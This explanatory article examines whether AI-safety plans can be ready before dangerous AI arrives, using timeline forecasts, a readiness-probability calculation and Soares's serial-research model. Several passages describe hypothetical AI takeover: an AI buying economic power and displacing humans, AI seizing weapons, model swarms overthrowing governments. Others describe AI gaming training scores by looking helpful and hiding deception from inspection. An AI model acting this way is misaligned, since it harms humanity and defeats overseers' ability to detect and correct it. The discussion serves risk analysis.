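# Deadline-based reasoning about AI risk: whether technical and policy plans can matter if dangerous AI is a few years away

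## What is the deadline argument about AI risk?

The deadline argument starts from the possibility that artificial intelligence able to cause a catastrophe will exist within a few years. If people finish a plan to reduce that risk too late to apply it by then, the plan cannot affect whether the catastrophe happens, however good it is. Anyone who accepts this argument has to ask how long a plan will take as well as whether it would work.

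The argument comes up mostly among researchers, policy analysts and forum writers who work on AI safety. They have made it more in blog posts and comment threads than in journals. They apply it to technical plans, such as a method for training an AI system that people can trust, and to policy plans, such as a law that limits what companies may build.

### The terms

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. A satnav that sends a lorry down a lane with a low bridge has a small alignment problem, because the driver asked for the shortest route but wanted one the lorry could use. The driver sees the bridge and brakes. The worrying case is a system so much more capable than its users that they cannot notice its mistake or cannot stop it.

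*Dangerous AI* means AI able to cause a catastrophe that humans could not reverse. Many writers use a different threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. Dangerous AI and AGI may not arrive at the same time.

The other terms concern time, and one example illustrates most of them. A traveller flies in thirty days to a country with yellow fever, and she needs a vaccine that takes about ten days to protect her.

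- The *arrival date* (T) is the time from now until dangerous AI exists. For the traveller, T is thirty days.
- The *lead time* (L) is the time between putting a plan into effect and its changing what happens. Hers is the ten days after the injection.
- The *deadline* is the latest moment at which people can put a plan into effect and still have it matter, which is T minus L. She must have the injection by day twenty.
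- The *completion time* (D) is the time from now until someone has worked a plan out well enough to put it into effect. If the clinic has no vaccine until day twenty-five, D is twenty-five, and she has missed her deadline although she has not yet left home.

Nobody knows T for AI the way the traveller knows when her flight leaves, so people put odds on it. A person's *timelines* are their probability distribution over the arrival date, and they are "short" if much of the probability lies within a few years. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion, three forecasters compare graphs of their distributions and look for the beliefs that make the graphs differ. One of them, Daniel, traces part of his disagreement with another, Ajeya, to the amount of computation he thinks training such a system will take, which he estimates to be a few factors of ten lower than she does. Completion times are uncertain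 too, so one can estimate only a plan's *readiness probability*, the chance that people complete it before its deadline.

The *point of no return*, the moment after which nobody can change the outcome, is a separate date and may come before any visible catastrophe. In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, one participant describes how this might happen with AI. An AI system gains economic power by ordinary means, paying people to do what it wants. It later replaces many of them with robots and gradually converts farmland to other uses. No human ever believes they are working towards the destruction of humanity. People lose the ability to change the outcome long before food runs short.

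People may also not recognise the point at which AI could take over from humanity. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that there is no clear test for it and expects people to disagree for years about whether it has been reached, much as they have disagreed about AGI. A plan to act only once dangerous AI is clearly close therefore risks starting late.

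### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous AI may exist by a date only a few years away.
2. A plan can affect the outcome only if people put it into effect far enough ahead of that date for it to work.
3. Some plans depend on scientific results that nobody has yet, and getting those results may take longer than the time that remains.
4. So those plans may be unable to affect the outcome.

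The steps follow from one another well enough. The disagreement is about the premises, and mostly about the first.

One reason to expect dangerous AI soon is that AI systems might take over AI research itself. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, splits this argument into two claims. The first is that AI systems will do all AI research and so improve very fast, leaving human experts far behind. Epoch AI finds this quite plausible, or at least sees no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it. The second is that a large supply of such systems will produce science-fiction technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI is much less sure of this, because a shortage of brilliant workers may not be the main thing holding technology back. Someone could therefore accept the first claim and still be unsure how soon very capable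 systems could do irreversible harm.

Others doubt that AGI is near. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* disputes the common intuition that AGI could come at any time because researchers have removed the obstacles that held back earlier systems. Removing an obstacle would lead to AGI if researchers had a design that lacked only that piece, but the people with this intuition don't claim to have a design and think they can do without one. The author partly agrees with them, since modern machine learning does produce systems that perform tasks without anyone needing to understand everything involved. The absence of a theory of intelligence is therefore weak evidence that AGI will come late.

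The second premise is false for most technologies, although it sounds obvious. A safety device that engineers invent after a plane crash can still prevent later crashes. The premise holds only if the first disaster leaves no later ones to prevent, which is why the definition of dangerous AI refers to a catastrophe that humans could not reverse. The deadline also depends on whether a smaller disaster happens first. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that an AI that got hold of a few nuclear weapons and fired them would probably hurt its own prospects, because humanity would heed the warning, unite and shut down AI research. Such a disaster would delay dangerous AI, but planning on one means hoping that it is the right size and comes at the right time.

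On the third premise, more money and people may help less than one would expect. Some research takes *serial time*, meaning calendar time that adding people can't shorten, because each step depends on the last. The strength of the premise depends on how much of the missing science is like this, which is an open question.

### A compact statement of the argument

The LessWrong discussion began with *Limit intelligent weapons*, in which Lucas Pfeifer urged the world to agree that the first step towards alignment is to stop building intelligent machines for killing people. He listed drone swarms, AI fighter pilots and robot dogs with mounted guns as examples that militaries already develop or use. He worried that malicious behaviour might emerge in some future AI, which would then have these weapons available.

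A commenter replied that access to weapons never determines whether everyone dies. Suppose an AI uses weapons in a way its operators don't want, and they try to stop it. If they eventually succeed, humanity survives, perhaps after a terrible disaster, and gets a second chance. If they never succeed, the AI could have acquired weapons for itself anyway. On this view, limits on weapons might well prevent great harm, but not extinction. The commenter added that nobody, including the people building the technology, has a reliable plan for the extinction case.

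Pfeifer accepted that the world would need a complete alignment strategy "in the long term", and suggested permanently integrating AI with human brains. He wanted to limit the possible damage before then. The commenter quoted "in the long term" and replied by giving dates.

The commenter estimates, as a plausible lower bound, that people would have to put a technological plan into effect within one or two years to influence the outcome, and that without one, AI that kills everyone would arrive in four years. This threshold is narrower than dangerous AI, which could do irreversible harm without killing anyone. The commenter thinks a deadline of six years and an arrival in eight are more likely, but adds that even six years is not much time for a plan that depends on fundamental science nobody has developed. The deadline comes two or three years before the catastrophe in the early case and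 two years before it in the likelier one. The discussion mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the figures count from that month at the earliest. Counting from then, the early deadline fell in 2024 or 2025 and the early catastrophe would come in 2027, while the likelier case puts the deadline in 2029 and the catastrophe in 2031.

The commenter offers the numbers as a personal judgement, without deriving them, and says that the lower bound is not a median forecast. The passing of the earliest deadline would therefore neither confirm nor refute them. The numbers also apply only to technological plans. Laws have their own lead time, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same.

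The commenter allows for one way out: AI might turn out fine by default, for reasons nobody reliably understands in advance. This would be *accidental safety*, a good outcome that no plan produced. The commenter thinks there is a good chance of it but calls betting the future of humanity on it "insane". These views are consistent, just as a passenger may think a plane with a faulty engine will probably land safely and still refuse to board.

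Even if the first AGIs are safe, they might fail to set up coordination strong enough to stop anyone from building misaligned ones, which would then kill everyone, including the first AGIs. To avoid this, either each new system would also have to be safe by accident, or the early systems would have to prevent the later dangerous ones. Otherwise, the world would face another deadline after the first safe AGI.

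### What the argument does not claim

The deadline argument starts from a real chance that dangerous AI will arrive within a few years, and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the date. Someone whose best guess is twenty years away can still take that chance seriously.

The deadline argument also does not claim that catastrophe is certain. The commenter says humanity is certain to face the risk eventually, because humans can already act on their own in pursuit of open-ended goals, so a machine could too. But humanity could face the risk without succumbing to it, and knowing that something is possible tells us very little about when it will happen. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* likewise argues that AGI is possible because evolution produced general intelligence, but it rejects the conclusion that AGI is therefore about to appear.

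Slow research may still be well worth doing. If dangerous AI is twenty years away, a fifteen-year research programme may finish in time, and it may be the only thing that solves the whole problem. But the deadline argument does show that the programme has little chance of helping if dangerous AI arrives early. An effort's *leverage* for a given arrival date is how much it improves the outcome if AI arrives then, and slow research has most of its leverage if AI arrives late.

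### Faster plans, or more time

People who accept the argument draw two different conclusions from it, and often run them together.

The first is to take the arrival date as given and choose plans with a shorter completion time or lead time. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, broadly takes this approach. The author finds it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory with no loss of capability, and is concerned that so few detailed plans for that case are public. That threshold concerns research skill, and dangerous AI might come some time after it. The post credits earlier attempts, including a checklist by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and a 2022 list by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

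A measure that can be adopted quickly may protect less well, as a mosquito net does compared with a vaccination. Pfeifer defended his proposal to limit weapons partly because it was feasible. He argued that such limits have far more support than a general ban on AI research, which could come in a later agreement. If the commenter is right, though, the first agreement would do nothing about extinction, and the second, which might, would be delayed as dangerous AI gets closer.

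The second conclusion is to delay the arrival of dangerous AI so that slower plans can meet their deadlines. Another reply to Pfeifer puts this first. It calls for an immediate stop to advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, which might leave enough time to find out how to design aligned AI, or to establish that the problem is too hard to solve reliably.

*Enough about AI timelines* goes further and plays down the forecasts. Its author leads PauseAI US, a group that protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause on frontier models until it is safe to proceed. The author thinks the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years. In the author's view, good estimates can still guide a person's own work or help persuade others, but a plan that is upset by every small revision is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. That is fair for small revisions, and a pause has the advantage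 of needing no new theory of alignment. But a pause can also come too late. Campaigning takes time, and so does putting the resulting rules into effect, so a pause that governments agree to in five years won't help if dangerous AI exists in four.

The two conclusions are compatible, and a quick measure might gain the time that a slow one needs. But quick and slow measures compete for the same people and money. One participant who sided with Pfeifer guessed that the quarrel over weapons was really about which paths are promising, which are a waste of time, and how much collective activism people have left in them, "given time on the clock".

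## How early must a plan be ready, given current estimates?

The time left to prepare a plan depends on which event forecasters are predicting. They predict several, and switching from one to another can move the plan's deadline by years, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

### Which date counts

Many forecasts concern the automation of AI research, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides into two milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the earlier one, the *automated coder*, as reached when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the later one, the *superhuman AI researcher*, as reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than have a team of the world's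 best human researchers and no AI.

Other forecasts concern human-level AI, for which AGI is a loose term. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter one, *top-expert-dominating AI*, meaning AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

The catastrophe itself also has more than one date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi separates the time when AIs are visibly in charge from the time when everyone is dead.

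A plan usually needs to be ready before the date of the catastrophe itself. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the deadline is the point of no return, when people working on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo thinks this point might come years before the usual milestones.

In his first example, a company has a superhuman AI system that it hasn't released. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The conquest of the world might still take years, but nobody can now prevent it. In the second, many AIs, none of them superhuman, have spread through the economy and are speeding up progress, while alignment research lags behind. So much money depends on them that any attempt to slow down meets too much political opposition. In the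 third, AI is impressive only at persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects will no longer take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo adds that influence over the future might fade over several years, and that the fading may already have begun.

His examples rule out different plans. If public debate has collapsed, a treaty has little chance, but a company could still adopt a safer training method without first winning a public argument. So a point of no return applies to particular actions. The phrase may also be too strong in politics, because political will comes and goes. For example, a treaty that has no support this year might gain some after an accident.

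None of this changes T, but it can change the deadline. If something like Kokotajlo's second or third example would rule out a plan before T minus L, the deadline is that earlier date. His first example could make the deadline slightly later than T minus L, because a plan might still help for some time after T if developers can keep a dangerous system contained.

The automation of AI research isn't the same as T either, because a system could be excellent at machine learning and still be unable to overpower anyone. But the gap may be small. Zvi expects a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build something better than people at nearly everything.

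Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, thinks there could be a further delay before such a system changes the economy. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), he compared the system to an astonishingly bright graduate who has never had a job, and said it could take six months to 20 years to reach the level of senior staff, depending on the job. This is a good reason to expect economic change to come later than superintelligence, but a weaker reason to expect dangerous AI to come later, because a system that couldn't run Apple might still be able to hack a power grid or design a weapon.

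### What forecasters currently expect

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because the length of coding tasks that AI can complete had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from five and a half months to four.

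The August revision was small. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a second way of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI was making programmers at the leading companies about 2 times as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. He assumed that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives an arrival date of around May 2028.

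The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, its own 2025 scenario, and judged that they were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the forecasters also allowed for much later dates. According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving after January 2035.

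The larger change came in November, after a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

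All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

The weight this deserves depends heavily on one report, which four METR researchers produced during 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. Using several methods, they estimate that the superhuman researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of those methods share some data or assumptions,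 though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Others changed their estimates in the same direction, but by less. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return that year, although he considers it unlikely.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, says that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He is describing how soon this could happen, and may well think a later date is more likely. According to Mother Jones, even people in AI safety mostly think such extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

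Ord's own forecast is much later. *Broad timelines* gives a median of 2038 and an 80% chance that the date is between 3 and 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Of all these estimates, his is the closest to a forecast of dangerous AI, and he described it to Wiblin as "the deadline for alignment". His date may be a little later than the arrival of dangerous AI, because he also requires the scientific speed-up. Even in that interview, which he gave in July before METR's report, he said he couldn't rule out nine months.

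The latest date comes from a panel of experts surveyed between April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their median forecast for AGI as 2050. The threshold is high: according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether such predictions can be graded, AI must beat the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel also had to forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. If experts argue about AGI for years after it arrives, as they may, the answer will be later than the arrival.

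Some well-known forecasts are of little use here. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee objects that Benaich did not define AGI. Without a definition, nobody can use the prediction to set a deadline, or find out at the end of 2027 whether it was right. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a long record, but Ord reproduces a graph in which its average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. A fall that large is better evidence that the forecasts are unsettled than of when AGI will come.

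Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it too, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that it would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

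This counts somewhat against the 2050 estimate, but eighteen months is a short record, and people can underestimate the next model and still be right that the last steps to AGI are hard. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that every group has moved its estimates earlier and that none looks especially reliable.

### Why nobody should average these figures

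The 2027 and 2050 dates are for different events, so their midpoint doesn't show how early a plan must be ready. The first is for a superhuman AI researcher, and the second is for a panel agreeing that AGI exists. The midpoint, 2038 or 2039, is nobody's forecast of either event, and it matches Ord's median for a third event only by coincidence.

The forecasts differ in the conditions they assume as well as the events they predict. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In August, it admitted that it had been unclear about this before and that its forecasters had been making different assumptions. The panel's date of 2050 assumes that the agreement comes before 2100.

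How much time a pause would add to a forecast depends on whether the forecast already accounts for slowdowns. If the forecaster assumed no slowdown, one can add the full length of the pause. If the forecaster already allowed for the chance that governments will intervene, adding the full pause counts part of the delay twice.

Some of the figures are different kinds of estimates. Lifland's 2027 is a median, so he thinks the event is about equally likely to come before or after it. Christiano's "as early as next year" describes an early possibility. The short forecasts also aren't fully independent, since the AI Futures Project and Zvi were both reacting to METR's report.

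The way to combine forecasts of the same event is to average their whole distributions. Ord suggests this for three forecasters who answered the same question in 2023, about when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs then done remotely. Averaging their three probabilities for each year gives a broad distribution that keeps both the early and the late dates.

To use a forecast of a different event, a planner first has to estimate the gap between that event and dangerous AI, and that gap can also be very uncertain. When Halstead estimated the time from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI in August, he capped it in his simulations at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. A planner who starts from the automated coder therefore has to account for uncertainty about both when it arrives and how long dangerous AI takes to follow.

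### The condition a plan has to meet

Suppose a planner now has a distribution for T. In symbols, a plan can matter only if

D + L < T

where D is the completion time and L is the lead time. The readiness probability is the chance that this holds.

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and it then takes another year or more to have much influence. He thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. So a book started now has about an 80% chance of having its effect before transformative AI arrives, even though five years sounds long to someone who takes short timelines seriously.

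Research is harder to treat this way, because nobody knows D. One then has to go through the possible arrival dates one by one. For each date, multiply the probability of that date by the chance that people will have completed the plan by its deadline. The sum is the readiness probability:

readiness = sum over each t of P(T = t) × P(D < t − L)

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, dangerous AI arrives in 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. A plan depends on unfinished research and takes 2 years to have an effect once the research is done. The time needed to finish the research follows an exponential distribution with a median of 10 years, so there is a 50% chance of finishing within 10 years and, if it isn't finished by then, a 50% chance of finishing in the 10 years after that.

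| Arrival date (T) | Probability | Deadline (T − L) | Chance that the plan is complete by then | Contribution to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | today | 0% | 0 points |
| 5 years | 30% | 3 years | 19% | 5.6 points |
| 10 years | 30% | 8 years | 43% | 12.8 points |
| 20 years | 20% | 18 years | 71% | 14.3 points |
| All dates | 100% | | | 32.7 points |

The plan has about a 33% chance of being ready in time. It has no chance if AI arrives in two years, because people would have to put it into effect today. The case where AI arrives in 20 years has only a one-in-five probability, but it accounts for 44% of the plan's overall chance.

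A planner who used only the average arrival date would overestimate the chance that the plan is ready in time. The average is 8.9 years, which leaves 6.9 years for research and gives a 38% chance. That figure is too high because each extra year adds less to the chance than the one before, so late arrival doesn't fully make up for early arrival. Moving the deadline from three years to eight adds 24 percentage points, and the next ten years add only 29.

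The result depends heavily on the distribution of T. If a planner changes the four probabilities to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% after reading the November forecasts, readiness drops to 21%. In the original example, half the probability already falls within five years, whereas Ord assigns only about a fifth to that period. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect dangerous AI at about the time AI overtakes top human experts, they would assign more probability to the next two years than either version of the example does.

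Delaying dangerous AI by one year in every case would raise readiness from 33% to 37%. Cutting this plan's lead time from two years to one, perhaps by getting companies to agree in advance to adopt the method, would have the same effect if the arrival dates didn't change, because the deadline depends only on the difference between T and L.

Delaying dangerous AI by a year and shortening a plan's lead time by a year may differ greatly in difficulty. The delay may require agreement among rival companies or governments, while shortening the lead time may only require one company to test its procedures before it needs them. However, a delay also gives every other plan an extra year.

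Most of the gain from either change comes from cases where dangerous AI arrives early, even though most of the plan's chance of being ready comes from cases where it arrives late. An extra year raises the chance of completion from 19% to 24% in the five-year case, but only from 71% to 73% in the 20-year case.

Doubling the speed of research helps more, cutting the median completion time from ten years to five and raising readiness to about 49%. This doesn't help if AI arrives in two years, because research that starts today would still not finish in time.

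The exponential distribution is optimistic in one respect because it allows the research to finish at any time, even next week, and gives it a 19% chance of finishing within three years. If the research has a minimum duration because some steps must be done in sequence, the earliest finishes are ruled out. With a minimum of ten years, the research can be ready in time only in the 20-year case, so the probability of readiness can't exceed that case's 20% probability. If the exponential wait starts only after those ten years, the probability of readiness is about 9%.

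### Planning for an early date

*Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions* sets a target date for someone who, in 2021, has a median estimate of 2051 for transformative AI. That person also thinks there is a 10% chance that it comes by 2036. A plan ready only in 2051 would have a 50% chance of being late, so the post uses 2036 as the target.

The post then allows five years to turn a solution sketched on a whiteboard into something that works in practice, which moves the date to 2031. Because projects usually overrun, it halves the ten years that remain. The target is now 2026, which leaves five years instead of the thirty that seemed available at first.

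The post uses numbers chosen to be easy to follow, and its choice of 10% is arbitrary. Its target year has now come, and many forecasts have moved much closer. Ord's median is about 12 years away, but his 10% point is 3 years away. Applying the same steps to Ord's figures, with the post's five-year lead time, people would have had to put the plan into effect about two years ago. With a two-year lead time, they would have one year left, or six months to meet an internal target.

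A plan that misses this target may still be useful. On Ord's view, there is a 90% chance that AI will arrive after the 10% point, in which case there may still be time. Working backwards gives a sensible date to aim for, and planners can use the readiness probability to work out how much they lose by missing it.

### How far to trust the model

The simplest version of the condition assumes that a plan has its full effect if it is ready even a day before the deadline and no effect if it is ready a day after. Kokotajlo's account of a gradual loss of influence suggests that a plan's effect instead declines the later it is ready.

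Suppose, in the worked example, that a late plan loses value steadily over two years, so that it keeps half its value after one year and none after two. Its expected value is then about 37% of what it would be worth if it were certain to be ready on time. Assuming instead that the plan keeps its full value until it is a year late, then loses all of it, gives almost the same figure. A planner can therefore use a sharp cutoff, provided that it falls near the middle of the gradual decline. Misplacing the cutoff by five years would matter much more.

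Some plans are worth nothing until they are finished, just as half a bridge carries no traffic. But a research programme may produce useful results along the way, such as a test that catches one kind of deception. Suppose that a first result gives a third of the benefit and has a median completion time of three years. It would have a 60% chance of being ready in time, and counting it would raise the programme's expected benefit from 33% of the full amount to about 42%. A planner who counts only the finished programme would underrate it, and might abandon it for something quick but much less useful.

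The weakest assumption is that D is independent of T. A commenter on the planning post argues that alignment research is much harder while AI models are small, so the date of transformative AI partly determines how fast the research can go. The commenter would want to test a method on an AI about as intelligent as a dog before relying on it, and no such AI existed at the time. The commenter also doubts that anyone in 2026 could be confident in a solution meant for 2050, and thinks researchers should work out a theory early and keep adapting it as AI grows.

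If the commenter is right, a later arrival of dangerous AI helps less than it seems to. In an extreme version of this view, useful work is possible only during the last five years before dangerous AI arrives. The lead time uses up two of those years, so researchers have three, whether AI comes in 5 years or 20. The chance of completion is then 19% in each of the three later cases, and the overall chance of being ready falls from 33% to 15%. The 20-year case is no longer especially important, because its first fifteen years contribute nothing.

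But D and T may also be linked in a way that helps. If AI arrives early because AI systems have become good at research, the same systems might speed up alignment research. Suppose they double its speed in the five-year case and change nothing in the others. The chance of finishing by that deadline then rises from 19% to 34%. The overall chance of being ready rises from 33% to 37%, the same gain as from a year's delay.

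## Can unfinished basic science be completed in a few years?

In the worked example, the missing research had a median completion time of ten years, but that number was only an illustration. A realistic figure depends on what is missing and how much faster extra people could find it.

A plan depends on basic science if money and engineering can't complete it without a new discovery. Building a longer bridge is mostly engineering, but no contractor could give a completion date for a bridge made of a material that nobody has found yet.

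### Three missing pieces

Nobody has a theory of how goals form in trained AI systems. Developers adjust billions of numerical settings until a system scores well, and any goals it has come from that process rather than being written in directly. Two systems might score equally well, one because it aims to help its users and the other because it aims for high scores and gets them by looking helpful. A theory would let developers predict which kind of system a training method will produce. Without one, a plan to train AI to care about people relies partly on guesswork.

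No one can reliably verify a neural network's internal reasoning. Researchers can read every number inside a network and identify some of the concepts they represent. But if researchers look for signs of deception and find none, the system may be honest, or it may be deceptive in a form they don't recognise. A company that plans to release a system only after checking its reasoning needs a method that can tell these cases apart.

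Safety also has no mathematical definition that a system could be checked against. Engineers can prove that a program never divides by zero because they can state exactly what that means. Nobody can be that exact about "this system will not harm people", which would require defining harm and describing how the system's outputs affect the world.

A plan can also avoid depending on such discoveries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it concentrates on safety measures that developers can quickly and easily add to current training methods. This approach leaves open whether those measures will be enough for systems much more capable than people.

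### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, thinks the total amount of research left matters less than how much of it must be done in sequence, and he sets out a simple model in *A note about differential technological development*.

In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic picture is 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 person-years fall into four chunks, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it.

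Suppose AGI is 26 years away. A project would complete all 900 person-years of the work that can be done in parallel, but it would also bring AGI two years closer by advancing AI. That would leave 24 years for chunks of serial work that each take 25, so Soares calls the trade "a death sentence".

This works only if the four chunks run in parallel. Done one after another, they would take 100 years, and the plan would already have failed before anyone offered the trade. Each chunk takes one person 25 years, so the whole serial part occupies four people, and adding more would not finish it sooner.

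The model also leaves out the time developers need to apply the results. If researchers finish after 25 years and applying the results takes even one more year, an arrival in 26 years is too early.

Soares chose 26 years to make his point, which is weaker for other arrival dates. The plan could lose two years and still finish if AGI is 40 years away, and it would not finish anyway if AGI is ten years away. The trade makes the plan fail only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thought AGI was equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years would give that a 4% chance, and might reasonably accept the risk in return for 900 person-years of useful work.

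His warning is stronger if the length of the serial work is also uncertain, because almost any lost year might then be the one the researchers needed. Uncertainty also makes parallel work slower than it looks, because the plan takes as long as its slowest chunk. If each of the four chunks independently has an even chance of finishing within 25 years, the chance that all four do is only 1 in 16.

Whether the project would bring AGI closer depends on how much serial research AGI still requires. A commenter on the post points out that if building AGI also required a lot of serial research, doing more parallel work on it would barely change the arrival date. The commenter suspects that Soares thinks little serial research remains. That seems a fair assumption, since much recent progress has come from larger training runs, which money can buy.

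The numbers are illustrative, and Soares says his real view is more complicated, but he thinks 25 years would be fast for this sort of science. If he is right, then under many current forecasts the missing science won't be finished in time without a long delay. If AI is ten years away, for example, it would have to be delayed by more than fifteen years for these chunks to matter.

### Which research is serial?

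Soares expects work that needs a theory of minds, or better concepts for thinking about them, to be mostly serial. Observing how AI systems behave is mostly parallel, because a thousand people can test a thousand behaviours at once. He can also imagine good transparency tools letting a very large group study one artificial mind together.

On this view, extra people would help most with verifying a network's reasoning, and least with a theory of goals or a definition of safety. But some parts of verification must also be done in sequence. Another commenter notes that researchers may have to find out how to interpret a new type of network before a large group can work on it.

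The serial work is also hard to identify in advance. One commenter on the post argues that researchers may learn which theoretical question matters only by running many experiments. An organisation that cut experiments to protect theoretical work might spend ten years on the wrong question.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares has also claimed that alignment researchers do not "stack". He means that adding a good researcher to a line of work does little to speed it up, because people with original ideas tend to pursue those instead.

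Adding researchers may raise the chance that at least one of them solves an alignment problem by the deadline. Suppose that each researcher, working alone, has a 10% chance. If ten researchers have independent chances, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If they all share the same mistaken assumption, their combined chance may be hardly better than 10%.

Even if Soares is right about stacking, hiring more researchers can help as long as they think differently from one another. More attempts can shorten work that mainly needs a lucky idea, though not work that has a true minimum duration.

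The claim is based on Soares's impression of a small, young field. Researchers who don't yet agree on what the problem is will naturally work separately, but they may begin to combine their efforts once they agree.

### Waiting for dangerous systems to study

The commenter on the planning post expected alignment research to become easier as AI models grow, and some people want to advance AI for that reason. Soares answers them in an invented conversation with a researcher who works on making AI more capable. He says it is based on real conversations.

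The researcher says that advancing AI now will provide an artificial mind to examine, and is willing to pause on the brink of dangerous AI. Soares replies that there won't be much time then, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, computer security is poor, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to go on.

The researcher concedes that few calendar years may be left by then, but expects many more researcher-years, because the danger will be obvious enough to interest the best scientists and there will be money in solving it. Soares answers that this helps only if little of the work has to be done in sequence. In his view, fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, and it takes a new generation to replace them. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

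Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, agrees in *Endgame safety for AGI* that some work has to wait until the end. For example, nobody can check an AGI's code for bugs before the code exists. But he points out that hurrying doesn't create extra time for this work. If AI arrives five years sooner, the final period also comes five years sooner, and alignment researchers have five fewer years to work before it.

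That reply assumes the final period stays the same length. The better argument for hurrying, which Byrnes links to Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah, is that starting early could lengthen that period. If developers find new methods now, while computing power is limited, progress might be more gradual than if they found the same methods later and could immediately run them on much larger machines. A commenter on Soares's post thinks each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth about 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future.

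Byrnes doubts this, because it requires guessing which obstacles researchers will meet and in what order. He also thinks the world already has far more computing power than AGI would need, in which case holding back today wouldn't make the final period shorter. He may be wrong about that, but hurrying would still mean losing years we are sure to have now for years we might not gain later.

If Soares and his imaginary researcher are both partly right, decades of serial work would have to fit into the last few years before dangerous AI arrives. But researchers can already study far more capable systems than existed when Soares wrote, and can start some of that work now.

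### How long do mathematical conjectures stay open?

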